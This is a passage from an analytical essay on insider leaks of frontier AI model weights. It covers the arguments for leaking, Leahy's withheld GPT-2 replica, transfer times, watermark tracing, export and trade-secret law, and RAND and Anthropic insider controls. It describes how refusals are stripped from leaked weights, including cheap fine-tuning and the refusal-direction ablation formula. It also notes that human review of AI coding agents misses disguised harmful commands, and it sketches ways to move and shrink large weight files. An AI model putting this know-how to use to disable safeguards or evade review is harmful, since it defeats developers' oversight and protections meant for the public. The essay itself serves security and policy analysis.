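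The weights themselves would be evidence in one kind of case, where a company has secretly trained its model to favour the company's interests or to obey a hidden instruction from its chief executive. Outsiders who held the weights could test for this repeatedly, without the company watching or quietly changing the model. But hidden behaviour can be very hard to find by trial and error, so the leaker would probably also have to supply a document describing roughly what to look for. A regulator or an independent laboratory could run the tests on a single copy, so even this case would not justify posting the weights as a torrent.

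### The argument against monopoly

Hall's worry about the bomb applies more naturally to weights, because a leak gives other people what the monopolist has. The argument for leaking depends on at least three premises: that one company has power nobody else can match, that nobody can stop the company from abusing it, and that a leak would spread the power without causing something worse.

In mid-2026 no company had that kind of lead. The companies with the best closed models had an advantage, but hardly a monopoly. *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* (AI Central, 2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, and that the gap had held steady through the first half of the year.

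That could change quickly if AI starts to do most AI research. A company with the best model could then use it to build a better one, and pull further ahead each time. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter, wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, the case against monopoly will get stronger as the models become more powerful. But the harm from a leak will grow too, so a principled employee may be most tempted to leak when leaking is most dangerous.

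An employee also can't easily know that nobody can restrain the company. Governments can regulate it, rivals can catch up, and other employees can resign or speak out. An employee who thinks all of these have failed could tell the public so, with documents, before leaking any weights. Hall had no comparable option in 1944 because he couldn't have told voters that the bomb was dangerous without revealing that it existed.

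The weakest premise is that a leak would spread power safely. Hall wanted two countries to deter each other. Deterrence depends on each side knowing who would attack it and being able to hit back. Publishing weights would give them to every government and criminal group with enough hardware, and anyone who used a model for an anonymous cyberattack would have much less reason to fear retaliation. Ordinary people would gain the least, because few of them can afford the chips to run a frontier model at scale.

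Hostile states would be among those best placed to use leaked weights. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised a similar worry in July 2026 when he explained his company's position on open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, summarises it as a fear that authoritarian governments would build models more powerful than American ones, and that people would use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Amodei has a commercial interest in closed models, but the point doesn't depend on him. Someone who distrusts an American company because nobody can hold it to account should distrust a dictatorship for the same reason. Some people outside the United States, though, would see an American monopoly as the greater danger.

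A leak would also do little to end a monopoly for good. The company would still have its researchers, its chips and its next model, and might regain its lead within months, although everyone else would keep the leaked model permanently.

### Free knowledge and deserving communities

The case for free knowledge starts from the fact that copying takes nothing from whoever has the original. Meta could still use LLaMA after it leaked. If sharing something helps people and no one loses anything by it, its owner should have a good reason for keeping it secret.

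But weights give people an ability more than knowledge. Researchers do learn from studying a model's internals, and they would learn more from studying the best models, but open-weight models already meet much of that need. Someone who mainly wanted to spread understanding would publish the company's training methods. That might well be a more damaging leak, because rivals could use the methods to build every later model too.

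A better argument about ownership is that the public may have some right to the models, because companies trained them on the writing of millions of people, mostly without asking. That could be a right to payment, or to a say in how companies use the models. A leak provides neither, and it puts the writers' work even further beyond their control.

People who say that a community deserves a tool usually have in mind a particular group that cannot get it. For Johansen it was Linux users, and for Shawn Presser, who spread LLaMA, it was individual hackers. This argument depends on need, which is smaller than it was in 2023 because hobbyists can now lawfully download models that are only months behind the leading ones. Many of the claimed benefits of open weights also require a licence. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) says that hospitals, schools and small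 businesses could adapt such models and run them on their own computers without depending on one supplier, but few of these organisations would risk running a stolen model.

The argument is strongest for models that a company has withdrawn. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Leaking a retired model would do its developer relatively little harm and would give users who are attached to it a model they can't get elsewhere. But the developer could release such a model itself, and users can ask it to.

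### The dispute inside the industry

Microsoft's letter, dated 24 July 2026, uses the argument against monopoly to support the lawful release of model weights. It warns that concentrating AI in a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure", and that attackers can breach closed models too. It says defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. It also acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Willison counted 235 signatory companies. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although they sell mostly closed models, while Anthropic did not join.

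Four days later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. Willison counted 1,324 names by early August. According to Mowshowitz, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, so most of these employees were hardly defying their employers.

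The two letters don't contradict each other, and OpenAI supported both. Someone might want cheap open models for everyday work and also a way to slow the most advanced research. But a leak of a frontier model would satisfy neither group. Microsoft's letter treats "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" as a legitimate concern. People who want to pace development have an even stronger reason to oppose a leak, because a slowdown is easier to arrange among a few companies than among everyone who has downloaded the weights.

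Some employees openly reject a policy that their employer is considering. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes how staff of both companies urged limits on military uses of AI while their employers were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon. The signers accused the government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in. They made their case publicly without disclosing anyone's secrets.

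Support for open weights is therefore a very poor sign that someone intends to leak. Suppose half the staff of the 1,000-person company favoured open weights, and the one leaker was among them. An employer who flagged everyone with that opinion would be right about one person in 500, a far lower rate than with the imaginary test. Flagging them would also teach staff to hide their opinions, which would make it harder to dissuade anyone who was thinking of leaking.

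### A student who changed his mind

Persuasion has worked at least once. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news and spam. Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate in Munich, thought this was a mistake and set out to build his own copy. The work, which he describes in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, took about 200 hours and cost him €600 to €800, because Google lent him the expensive chips for free.

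Leahy announced that he would publish the model on 1 July, "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He wrote a long essay defending the plan and invited people to argue with him. He thought releasing it might help society learn to deal with machine-written misinformation. He intended to override OpenAI's decision on principle, but this was not a leak, since he had worked from the company's published description and owed it no secrecy.

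Three people from OpenAI talked to Leahy for an hour. He liked them but still wasn't convinced. Then Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an argument that did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. He said that someone would eventually build a dangerous model, and that by then researchers would need an established habit of respecting each other's safety concerns. Overriding OpenAI now would weaken that habit. On 13 June 2019, Leahy announced in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would not release the model, though he still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself.

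Leahy gave up less than he had expected to. His *Addendum* reports that the copy was much worse than the original. On a standard test of predicting the last word of a passage, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and his model scored 109. He considered releasing it anyway, since it now seemed harmless, but decided that this would undermine his message. Because the copy was so poor, his change of mind is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Some people who followed the case thought he listened mainly because important people had treated him with respect. That is quite likely part of the reason, and it suggests that companies should be polite to people who threaten to defy them.

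Leahy did not turn against open models in general. In 2020 he helped found EleutherAI, which later trained and published several.

An employee who planned to leak weights could not announce a date and ask the internet for objections, as Leahy did. Leahy could do this because he had done nothing wrong, but an employee who announced a leak would lose their access the same day, so they would probably decide alone or among friends who agreed with them. A company that wants such a person to hear opposing arguments needs to give staff a safe way to raise doubts internally.

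Convincing one person not to release a model does not stop others from releasing it. Later in 2019, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published *OpenGPT-2*, their own replication of the model OpenAI had withheld. That November, OpenAI released the original, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and that determined people could replicate language models anyway.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about acting, even if everyone means well. If each of n people independently has a probability p of wrongly deciding to release something, the chance that at least one of them does so is

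1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 100 people each have an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of them leaks is about 63 per cent. With 50 people, it is still about 40 per cent.

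## Could leaked weights be recalled or made useless?

If someone leaked a frontier model's weights, the developer could not delete or disable other people's copies. It could get the file off the main hosting sites, sue companies that used it, and perhaps find out whose copy had leaked. The leak would probably matter most in its first few months, before lawful open-weight models caught up.

### From one page to several terabytes

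RC4's source code fits on a page, so in 1994 someone could leak it in an email. The largest LLaMA takes up 130 gigabytes. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their closed models, but these presumably take up terabytes too.

| File | Size | Time to send at 100 megabits per second |
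|---|---|---|
| RC4 source code | about 2 kilobytes | an instant |
| Largest LLaMA, two bytes per weight | 130 gigabytes | 3 hours |
| Kimi K3, half a byte per weight | 1.4 terabytes | 31 hours |
| Kimi K3, two bytes per weight | 5.6 terabytes | 5 days |

Transfer time matters most at the start of a leak, because nobody else has a complete model until the leaker has uploaded every part of it once. Uploading 5.6 terabytes from home would take at least five days, and the developer might find the torrent and get the connection cut off before the upload finished. But a leaker who first moved the file to a rented server with a 10-gigabit connection could upload it from there in about 75 minutes.

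Hosting such a file is also expensive. At nine cents a gigabyte, a common list price for cloud storage, each download of the full Kimi K3 would cost the host about $500. A torrent spreads this cost among the people who download the file.

Quantising also helps the leaker, because storing each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes reduces the file to a quarter of its size. The Norwegian judges in the DeCSS case were reassured by how slowly films could be sent online in 1999, but compression and connection speeds soon improved.

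Running the model is a bigger obstacle than copying it. A computer must hold all the weights in fast memory to answer at a useful speed. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed. One of Nvidia's larger data-centre chips holds 288 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them could hold the compressed Kimi K3 with memory left over. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy, but tens of dollars an hour to rent. A small criminal group could therefore afford to run a leaked frontier model, though not thousands of copies at once.

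Most hobbyists would have to wait for a smaller model. According to a 2025 estimate listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, models small enough to run on a home graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

Governments could still intervene after a leak by, for example, restricting rented computing. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints after weights become public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold Morrison Foerster gives is equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule could hinder a Chinese company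 trying to offer a leaked American model to millions of customers from data centres abroad, but it would not stop anyone from renting a single server.

### Why nobody can patch or revoke a leaked copy

When a developer finds that its hosted model gives dangerous answers, it can retrain the model or add a filter, and every customer gets the change at once. These fixes don't reach a leaked copy, which has no connection to the developer. People install security updates for ordinary software because the updates protect them, but someone misusing a leaked model has no reason to want a version that refuses more.

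The administrators of AACS, the film encryption system, could at least stop a leaked key from opening new discs. This worked, to the extent it did, because people kept wanting new films. The holder of a leaked model, by contrast, already has everything needed to run it.

The holder of leaked weights can also remove the model's refusals cheaply. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most refusals from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 with one graphics chip and less than $200. They trained a small set of extra numbers that adjust the model's behaviour and left the original weights unchanged. The modified model refused about 1 per cent of the harmful requests on two tests.

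Another method needs no training at all. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on a single direction in the model's internal state, the long list of numbers that it updates as it reads. To find the direction, they ran the model on harmful and harmless requests and took the difference between the average states. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, and W is a matrix of weights that adds to the internal state, the edit is

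W′ = W − r rᵀW

This subtracts the part of W's output that points along r. The model can then barely represent "I should refuse", but it keeps most of its other abilities. This edit may work less well on newer models, but someone with the weights can try as many other methods as they like without the developer watching.

A developer could try to hide the leaked weights by flooding file-sharing sites with broken copies, as record companies did with songs in the early 2000s. This might delay people for a day or two. But a working model is easy to recognise, and once someone had found a working copy, they could publish its checksum, a short code that others can use to check that they have the same file.

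### What a watermark can trace

Mistral did not explain how the watermark in Miqu worked, but a simple one could work as follows. The developer gives each customer a copy in which it has raised or lowered every weight by a tiny amount ε, following a secret list of signs sᵢ (each +1 or −1) that is different for each customer. When a copy leaks, the developer subtracts its original weights from the leaked ones, which leaves a difference dᵢ for each weight. It then computes a score for each customer:

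T = (1/n) Σ sᵢdᵢ

T is about ε for the customer whose copy leaked. For everyone else, the positive and negative terms cancel out, so T is close to zero.

This kind of mark is hard to destroy by accident. If the leaker compresses or fine-tunes the model, each weight typically changes by a further σ. Those changes are unrelated to the secret signs, so they mostly cancel out in the score, leaving about σ/√n. With a billion marked weights, √n is about 31,600. Even if the further changes were 1,000 times larger than the mark, the right customer's score would be more than 30 standard deviations above zero.

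A careful leaker could do more to hide the mark. Shuffling the neurons within a layer reorders the weights without changing the model's behaviour, though the developer could undo this by matching each neuron to the most similar one in the original. Someone with two customers' copies could average them, but that only halves each mark, and the score would then point to both customers. Training a new model to imitate the leaked one would remove the mark entirely, but it would cost much more and usually lose some quality.

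The main weakness of a watermark is that it identifies the leaked copy but not the person who leaked it. If 50 people at a customer's office had access to the file, any of them could have leaked it, or an outsider could have stolen it. If a developer's own employees all work from one shared copy, the watermark cannot distinguish between them.

A developer can also train its model to respond to a secret phrase with an unusual, predetermined answer. It could then send that phrase to a suspicious online service to check whether the service was running its model. This would help it catch a company selling access to leaked weights, but not someone running them in private.

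Watermarks in a model's *output*, such as Google's SynthID for text, would be no use after a leak. They come from the software that picks each word, and someone running leaked weights can use different software.

### How many months would a leak bring forward?

Unless the developer had withdrawn the model or kept it private, people could already use it through the developer's service, with its safeguards. A leak would give them unrestricted access sooner than lawful open-weight models would. If open-weight models are G months behind the best closed ones, and the leaked model came out a months ago, the leak brings that access forward by

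G − a

months. With a gap of six months and a model two months old, the answer is four.

Epoch AI (2026) estimated an average gap of four months in general ability, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October it estimated a gap of six to seven months in cyber abilities. The table applies both estimates.

| When the leak happens | General ability (months gained) | Cyber ability (months gained) |
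|---|---|---|
| Two months after release | 2 | 4–5 |
| On release day | 4 | 6–7 |
| Two months before release | 6 | 8–9 |

The worst leak would therefore be of a finished but unreleased model, which may also have had less safety testing.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, most of which probably make it too optimistic. One is that the gap stays the same. Epoch AI's estimate for October 2025 was about three months, so the gap has not changed much, but governments could widen it. In July 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Washington and Beijing had both signalled that they would rein in open-weight models, and China has since drafted its controls. If companies stopped publishing their best weights, a leaked model could stay ahead of lawfully published ones for years.

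Another assumption is that past gaps predict how long open models will take to catch up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that on one index in June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, which a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month gap doesn't show how long open models would need to get from 51 to 60, because it only measures how much earlier a closed model reached 51.

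*How far behind are open models?* uses a different method that has a related problem. It measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score on a benchmark. It leaves out scores that no open model has reached yet, and some of these may turn out to have the longest gaps, so it could underestimate the average gap.

The formula also treats an open-weight model with the same benchmark score as an equal substitute. But a developer who plans to publish a model can remove dangerous material from its training data. That model might match the leaked one in general but be much less useful for, say, making pathogens, so the leaked model could remain the best available for that purpose long after the calculated window had closed. Rivals could also train their own models on the leaked model's answers, so its effects would continue after other models had caught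 up with it.

Four months is long enough for serious harm. WannaCry struck four weeks after the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, and NotPetya struck about ten weeks after the release. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users. A leaked model half a year ahead would presumably produce attacks more cheaply or against harder targets.

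The harm depends on what defenders would have done with those months. A leak during a restricted release like that of Mythos Preview would give attackers the model while companies were still fixing their software. If defenders would have wasted the time, the leak would mostly make the same attacks happen sooner.

### Are weights speech?

American courts have agreed that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. People don't write weights and hardly ever read them. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, concludes from this that these rulings do not cover weights, which work only as instructions to a machine. Critics of a California AI safety bill argued against it on First Amendment grounds, saying that weights are like code, and code is speech. Contributors who discussed the bill in Lawfare called this argument "quite weak".

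Another Lawfare article takes the other side, arguing that language models have a clear claim to be "a form of pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they are made of. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling need and restrict speech as little as possible. Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, defends the models' outputs instead. He argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set guardrails.

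The claim that weights are only machine instructions seems closer to the existing cases, but it goes slightly too far, because researchers who study the inside of models do learn from weights. Bartholdi's argument about editorial control would help a developer that wanted to publish its own model, but it would do little for a leaker, who made none of the editorial choices and is overriding the company that did.

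Someone who reposts leaked weights might cite a 2001 Supreme Court decision that protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call. The host had no part in the recording, and the call concerned a public dispute. The comparison is weak because a file of weights is not speech about public affairs. California's supreme court rejected a similar argument in Bunner's case because the DVD secrets were purely technical.

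Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to restrict them for what they do, as the courts allowed in Corley's case. A law against publishing weights that help people make biological weapons would have a good chance of surviving on those grounds.

A licensing system would be more vulnerable, because the appeal judges' objections in Bernstein's case, such as the lack of court review, would also apply to a badly designed licence for weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, told the US government that it might have to tailor its policies on open models to the First Amendment.

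### Export control from January 2025 to December 2026

The short-lived American control on closed weights required a licence for every destination, including allied countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that storing weights abroad made theft more likely, even with a trusted company. The bureau focused on weights because a model's architecture is often public, or can be worked out more easily than new weights can be trained.

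The control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to JD Supra. It exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain. The second exemption makes sense when developers publish weights on purpose, since guarding a model achieves little if anybody can download a better one. But if a leaked model had counted as open, a leak of the best model would have exempted every weaker closed model.

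Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, pointed out that the rule was still in the regulations. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that a blanket refusal to enforce was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, warned exporters that they might still face penalties, because the government has five years to bring a case. The bureau formally withdrew the control on 19 November 2026, noting that nobody had ever enforced it.

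In the meantime, the government had found another way to restrict a model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the order also covered its foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

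Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the order was lawful, because someone who prompts the model never receives the model itself, but it accepts that handing over the weights probably would count as releasing controlled technology. The bureau has long drawn a similar line for ordinary software. Letting foreigners download a program is an export, but letting them use it on an American server generally isn't, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

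In December 2026, posting a closed model's weights online would probably be an export, but it would seldom need a licence. It would need one if the weights went to an embargoed country or a banned user, or if the department had sent a letter about that model. A torrent reaches embargoed countries too, so prosecutors would have some basis for a case.

The government would have a weaker case against people who passed the file on. The official text of the export rules, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, exempts unclassified technology or software that has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". SLAC's *Publicly Available* page explains that posting it on a public website is enough. The quoted words do not settle whether the owner has to agree. If the owner does not, the first upload might break the law and yet make every later one legal, much as John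 Gilmore argued when he posted Merkle's paper in 1989. The government could close this gap by writing an exception to the exemption, as it already has for some encryption software and for files that let people make guns at home.

### Trade secrets and copyright

A developer whose weights leaked would probably turn first to trade secret law. It could seek damages from the leaker, both under that law and for breaking a confidentiality agreement, but no employee could repay the cost of training a frontier model.

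Criminal law is an imperfect fit for an ideological leaker. The main federal crime of trade secret theft carries up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must show that the accused intended to turn the secret "to the economic benefit of anyone other than the owner". A leaker could say that they wanted no one to profit. Prosecutors might answer that a free frontier model obviously benefits whoever downloads it, but the defence would be worth trying. In 2021 the Supreme Court also held that people do not break the federal computer-crime law's rule against exceeding authorised access merely by misusing files they were allowed to open. That would help an employee whose job included access to the weights, though not one who got round the company's access controls.

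Federal law also protects an employee who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected crime, but this would not cover posting the weights as a torrent.

People who download a leaked secret can be liable if they know, or should know, that someone took it improperly. After a widely reported leak, a company could hardly claim ignorance. But trade secret protection ends once the secret is generally known, which is why the DVD industry lost in Bunner's case. The size of the file might help a developer. If the developer got a five-terabyte upload removed before more than a handful of people had a complete copy, a judge could well find that the weights were still secret. After a few weeks of free downloads, that argument would fail. The training methods would remain secret either way.

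Copyright would last much longer, if it applies to weights. In the United States only a human can be the author of a copyrighted work, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 when it rejected a claim for a picture made by a machine. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets each weight. The Supreme Court has also held that effort and expense alone do not earn a copyright. Developers can answer that people chose the data, the architecture and the goals of training, and that the statute defines a computer program broadly, as instructions used "directly or indirectly" to bring about a result. No American court has decided whether weights can be copyrighted.

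AI companies are in an awkward position to claim copyright in leaked weights. When writers sue over the use of their books in training, the companies tend to argue that a model stores statistical patterns and not anyone's expression. The more convincing that argument is, the harder it is for a company to call the weights its own creative work.

### What takedowns could still do

A copyright claim can get a file removed even if the copyright is doubtful. Under American law, a website avoids liability for its users' uploads if it promptly removes material after a copyright owner complains, so it has little reason to examine the claim. The uploader can object, and the site may then restore the file within about two weeks unless the owner sues. But to object, the uploader must give a real name and accept a court's jurisdiction, which an anonymous leaker is unlikely to do. Meta sent GitHub this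 kind of complaint about the LLaMA download scripts hosted there.

No such procedure exists for trade secrets. American law mostly shields websites from liability for what users post, probably including liability under federal trade secret law. In 2018, a federal judge in Massachusetts relied on that protection to dismiss a federal trade secret claim against Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers. So a developer that could not claim copyright would have to rely on a site's own rules or the goodwill of the people who run it. Hugging Face would presumably cooperate over a dangerous frontier model, since it depends on the trust of companies that publish there.

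Takedowns achieve little against a model as small as LLaMA, because anyone can download the torrent and run the model at home. They could achieve considerably more against a frontier model, because most people cannot run several terabytes of weights and would use the model only if a company hosted it and sold access by the token. Such companies would be identifiable, with money and other customers to lose, and as easy to sue as the firms that obeyed the DVD rulings. Cloud providers could also ban the model in their terms, although they can't easily see what a customer does on a rented server.

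Hosting sites could automatically block exact copies by their checksums. Compressing or merging a model changes its checksum, so sites would also need to compare a sample of each upload's weights with the developer's originals, much as in a watermark test. That would catch most lightly altered copies, which the search for NovelAI's stolen weights would have missed.

Removing leaked weights quickly would matter more than removing every copy. Meta disabled the leaked LLaMA link within two hours of Shawn Presser publicising it, but he still had all four models. If the file were many times larger, most downloaders might have only a useless fragment after two hours. A slow or heavy-handed campaign could draw more attention to the leak, as happened when the AACS administrators' legal notices made a little-noticed key famous.

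Sites in countries that wanted the model to spread might ignore takedown requests. Takedowns would least affect those with their own chips and engineers, including the intelligence services of hostile states.

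## How can developers guard weights against their own staff?

A developer can do little about its weights once copies are circulating, so it has to prevent the first leak. Some employees work with the weights every day, so they don't have to break in as hackers do. The prospect of dismissal or prison deters most people, but not someone like Snowden, who expected to face charges. A developer therefore also needs controls that make a leak difficult, or slow enough for someone else to notice and stop it.

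### RAND's five security levels

AI companies take much of their vocabulary for this problem from RAND's 2024 report on securing weights. RAND drew mainly on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. It identified 38 ways to get at weights, including unpatched software, bribery, a planted job applicant and a military takeover of the data centre. RAND sorted attackers by capability rather than motive, so it treats someone who leaks on principle like any other insider.

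RAND then set out five security levels, which build on one another.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Staff get only the access their jobs require, and the company logs it |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers, and the company tracks every copy |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, approval by more than one person, software that hinders copying, an insider-threat programme |
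| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encrypted processing, occasional integrity tests of employees |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who has access |

RAND left insiders out of level 2, although it called them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. The company could keep out most professional hackers and still have no real defence against an engineer with a login. Level 3 covers insiders and crime syndicates together because defending against either takes a similar investment. In 2024 RAND thought level 5 was not yet possible, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

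### Secrets that fit in a conversation

A company can keep its weights, a single large file, in a few places, but the methods behind them are much harder to confine. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a companion study on these methods that RAND published in July, lists 44 ways they could escape. An employee can give away a valuable technique in a few lines of code or a short conversation. Experts consulted for the study thought even weak adversaries could easily exploit human routes like these.

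Algorithmic methods are valuable because better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection for these methods, parallel to those for weights. They mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which means that each person learns only the part they need. At the two highest levels, a company might have to put researchers in isolated buildings, vet them to government standards, and restrict their travel and communications.

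A principled leaker who could not copy the weights might leak the methods instead, but ordinary people could not run a model with the methods alone.

### Defences that do not depend on fear

The simplest defence is to give fewer people access. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights in any year, independently of the others. By the same formula as for the unilateralist's curse, the chance of at least one leak a year is 0.5 per cent with 50 people and 18 per cent with 2,000. Over five years, the chances are 2.5 and 63 per cent. Nobody knows the true rate, but if it is low, the risk is roughly proportional to the number of people with access. Limiting access works well against ideological leakers because the company does not have to identify them, which screening does badly. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how far to go. Some insisted that weights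 cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or impractical.

Two-person approval prevents anyone from accessing the weights alone. If colleagues refused 19 out of 20 improper requests, the yearly risk from the 2,000 people would drop from 18 per cent to about 1 per cent. A principled leaker may be willing to go to prison but still has to deceive or persuade a colleague. Asking for help gives the colleague a chance to change the leaker's mind, much as Buck Shlegeris talked Connor Leahy out of releasing his copy of GPT-2.

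Approval only works if the approver pays attention. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 describes a similar weakness in its supervision of AI coding agents. Employees review many of the agents' proposed commands, but this review appears weak against even simply disguised harmful commands, probably because almost every command is harmless and people stop looking closely. Someone who approves 30 routine requests for weight access a week could easily fall into the same habit.

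The third defence is an interface that lets staff use a model without being able to read its weights. Most staff need to send it questions, run tests or train it further, and software on the server can do this and return only the results. Researchers who study a model's internals need more, but they can often submit code to run next to the weights. RAND thinks such interfaces ease the dispute about how many people should have access, because a company can let many people work with a model while very few can copy it. RAND also recommends keeping the interface simple enough for reviewers to check thoroughly.

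These interfaces don't protect the weights from the administrators who run the servers, and Snowden had that kind of job. Encrypted processing, usually called confidential computing, is meant to do so. The weights stay encrypted in storage and in transit, and only a protected part of the chip can decrypt them. Before it receives the key, the chip has to prove that it is running approved software. An administrator can then restart or repair the machine without seeing the weights. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 they did not think it was ready for everyday use. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its security targets, shows that in February 2026 the company was considering a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development. By April it had chosen two other projects.

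The last defence relies on the size of the file. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so at one megabit per second it would take

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 million seconds

or about 93 days, to leave the building. The full version of Kimi K3, at 5.6 terabytes, would take 17 months. One megabit per second is still enough to send text to several hundred people at once at a comfortable reading speed. A leaker who doesn't mind being caught afterwards needs only one uninterrupted night on a fast connection. A limit like this would give the security team months to catch them before they finished.

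RAND's experts also disagreed about this bandwidth limit. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Both could be right, depending on the system. A popular chatbot sends out far more than a megabit per second in total, and engineers regularly have to move whole models between data centres. The limit is easiest to apply to a server that only answers questions.

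### What Anthropic promises, and whom it leaves out

Anthropic has published more about insider threats than most developers have. In October 2024 it described plans to replace permanent access to weights with temporary access. To get access, an employee would have to give a reason, confirm their identity with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights on its systems to expose anyone who opened them. Its February 2026 report lists ten controls now in place, including two-person approval and limits on outgoing data.

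Yet Anthropic does not say that these controls would stop the employees best placed to leak. It calls its current protections ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3, distinct from RAND's level 3). On 14 May 2025, it changed its policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the people ASL-3 has to stop. Until then, it had expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under the influence of a state. Sophisticated insiders were still excluded in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's latest risk assessment. In that assessment, Anthropic said that no frontier developer could reliably stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers.

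Anthropic's standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. The label is misleading because it depends on a person's access rather than their skill. An ordinary engineer who went through the normal approval process and then leaked the weights would count as sophisticated. The standard therefore mostly covers insiders who couldn't easily get near the weights anyway.

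Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains, in its record of past changes, that the standard was meant to prevent large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal the model, so Anthropic judged that they added little to the risk.

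That argument works for a thief who keeps the model or sells it to one buyer, but not for an ideological leaker, who would post the weights for everyone. A single employee could give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not fix this afterwards the way it can fix a jailbreak. Having few employees capable of a leak makes one less likely without reducing the harm it would do.

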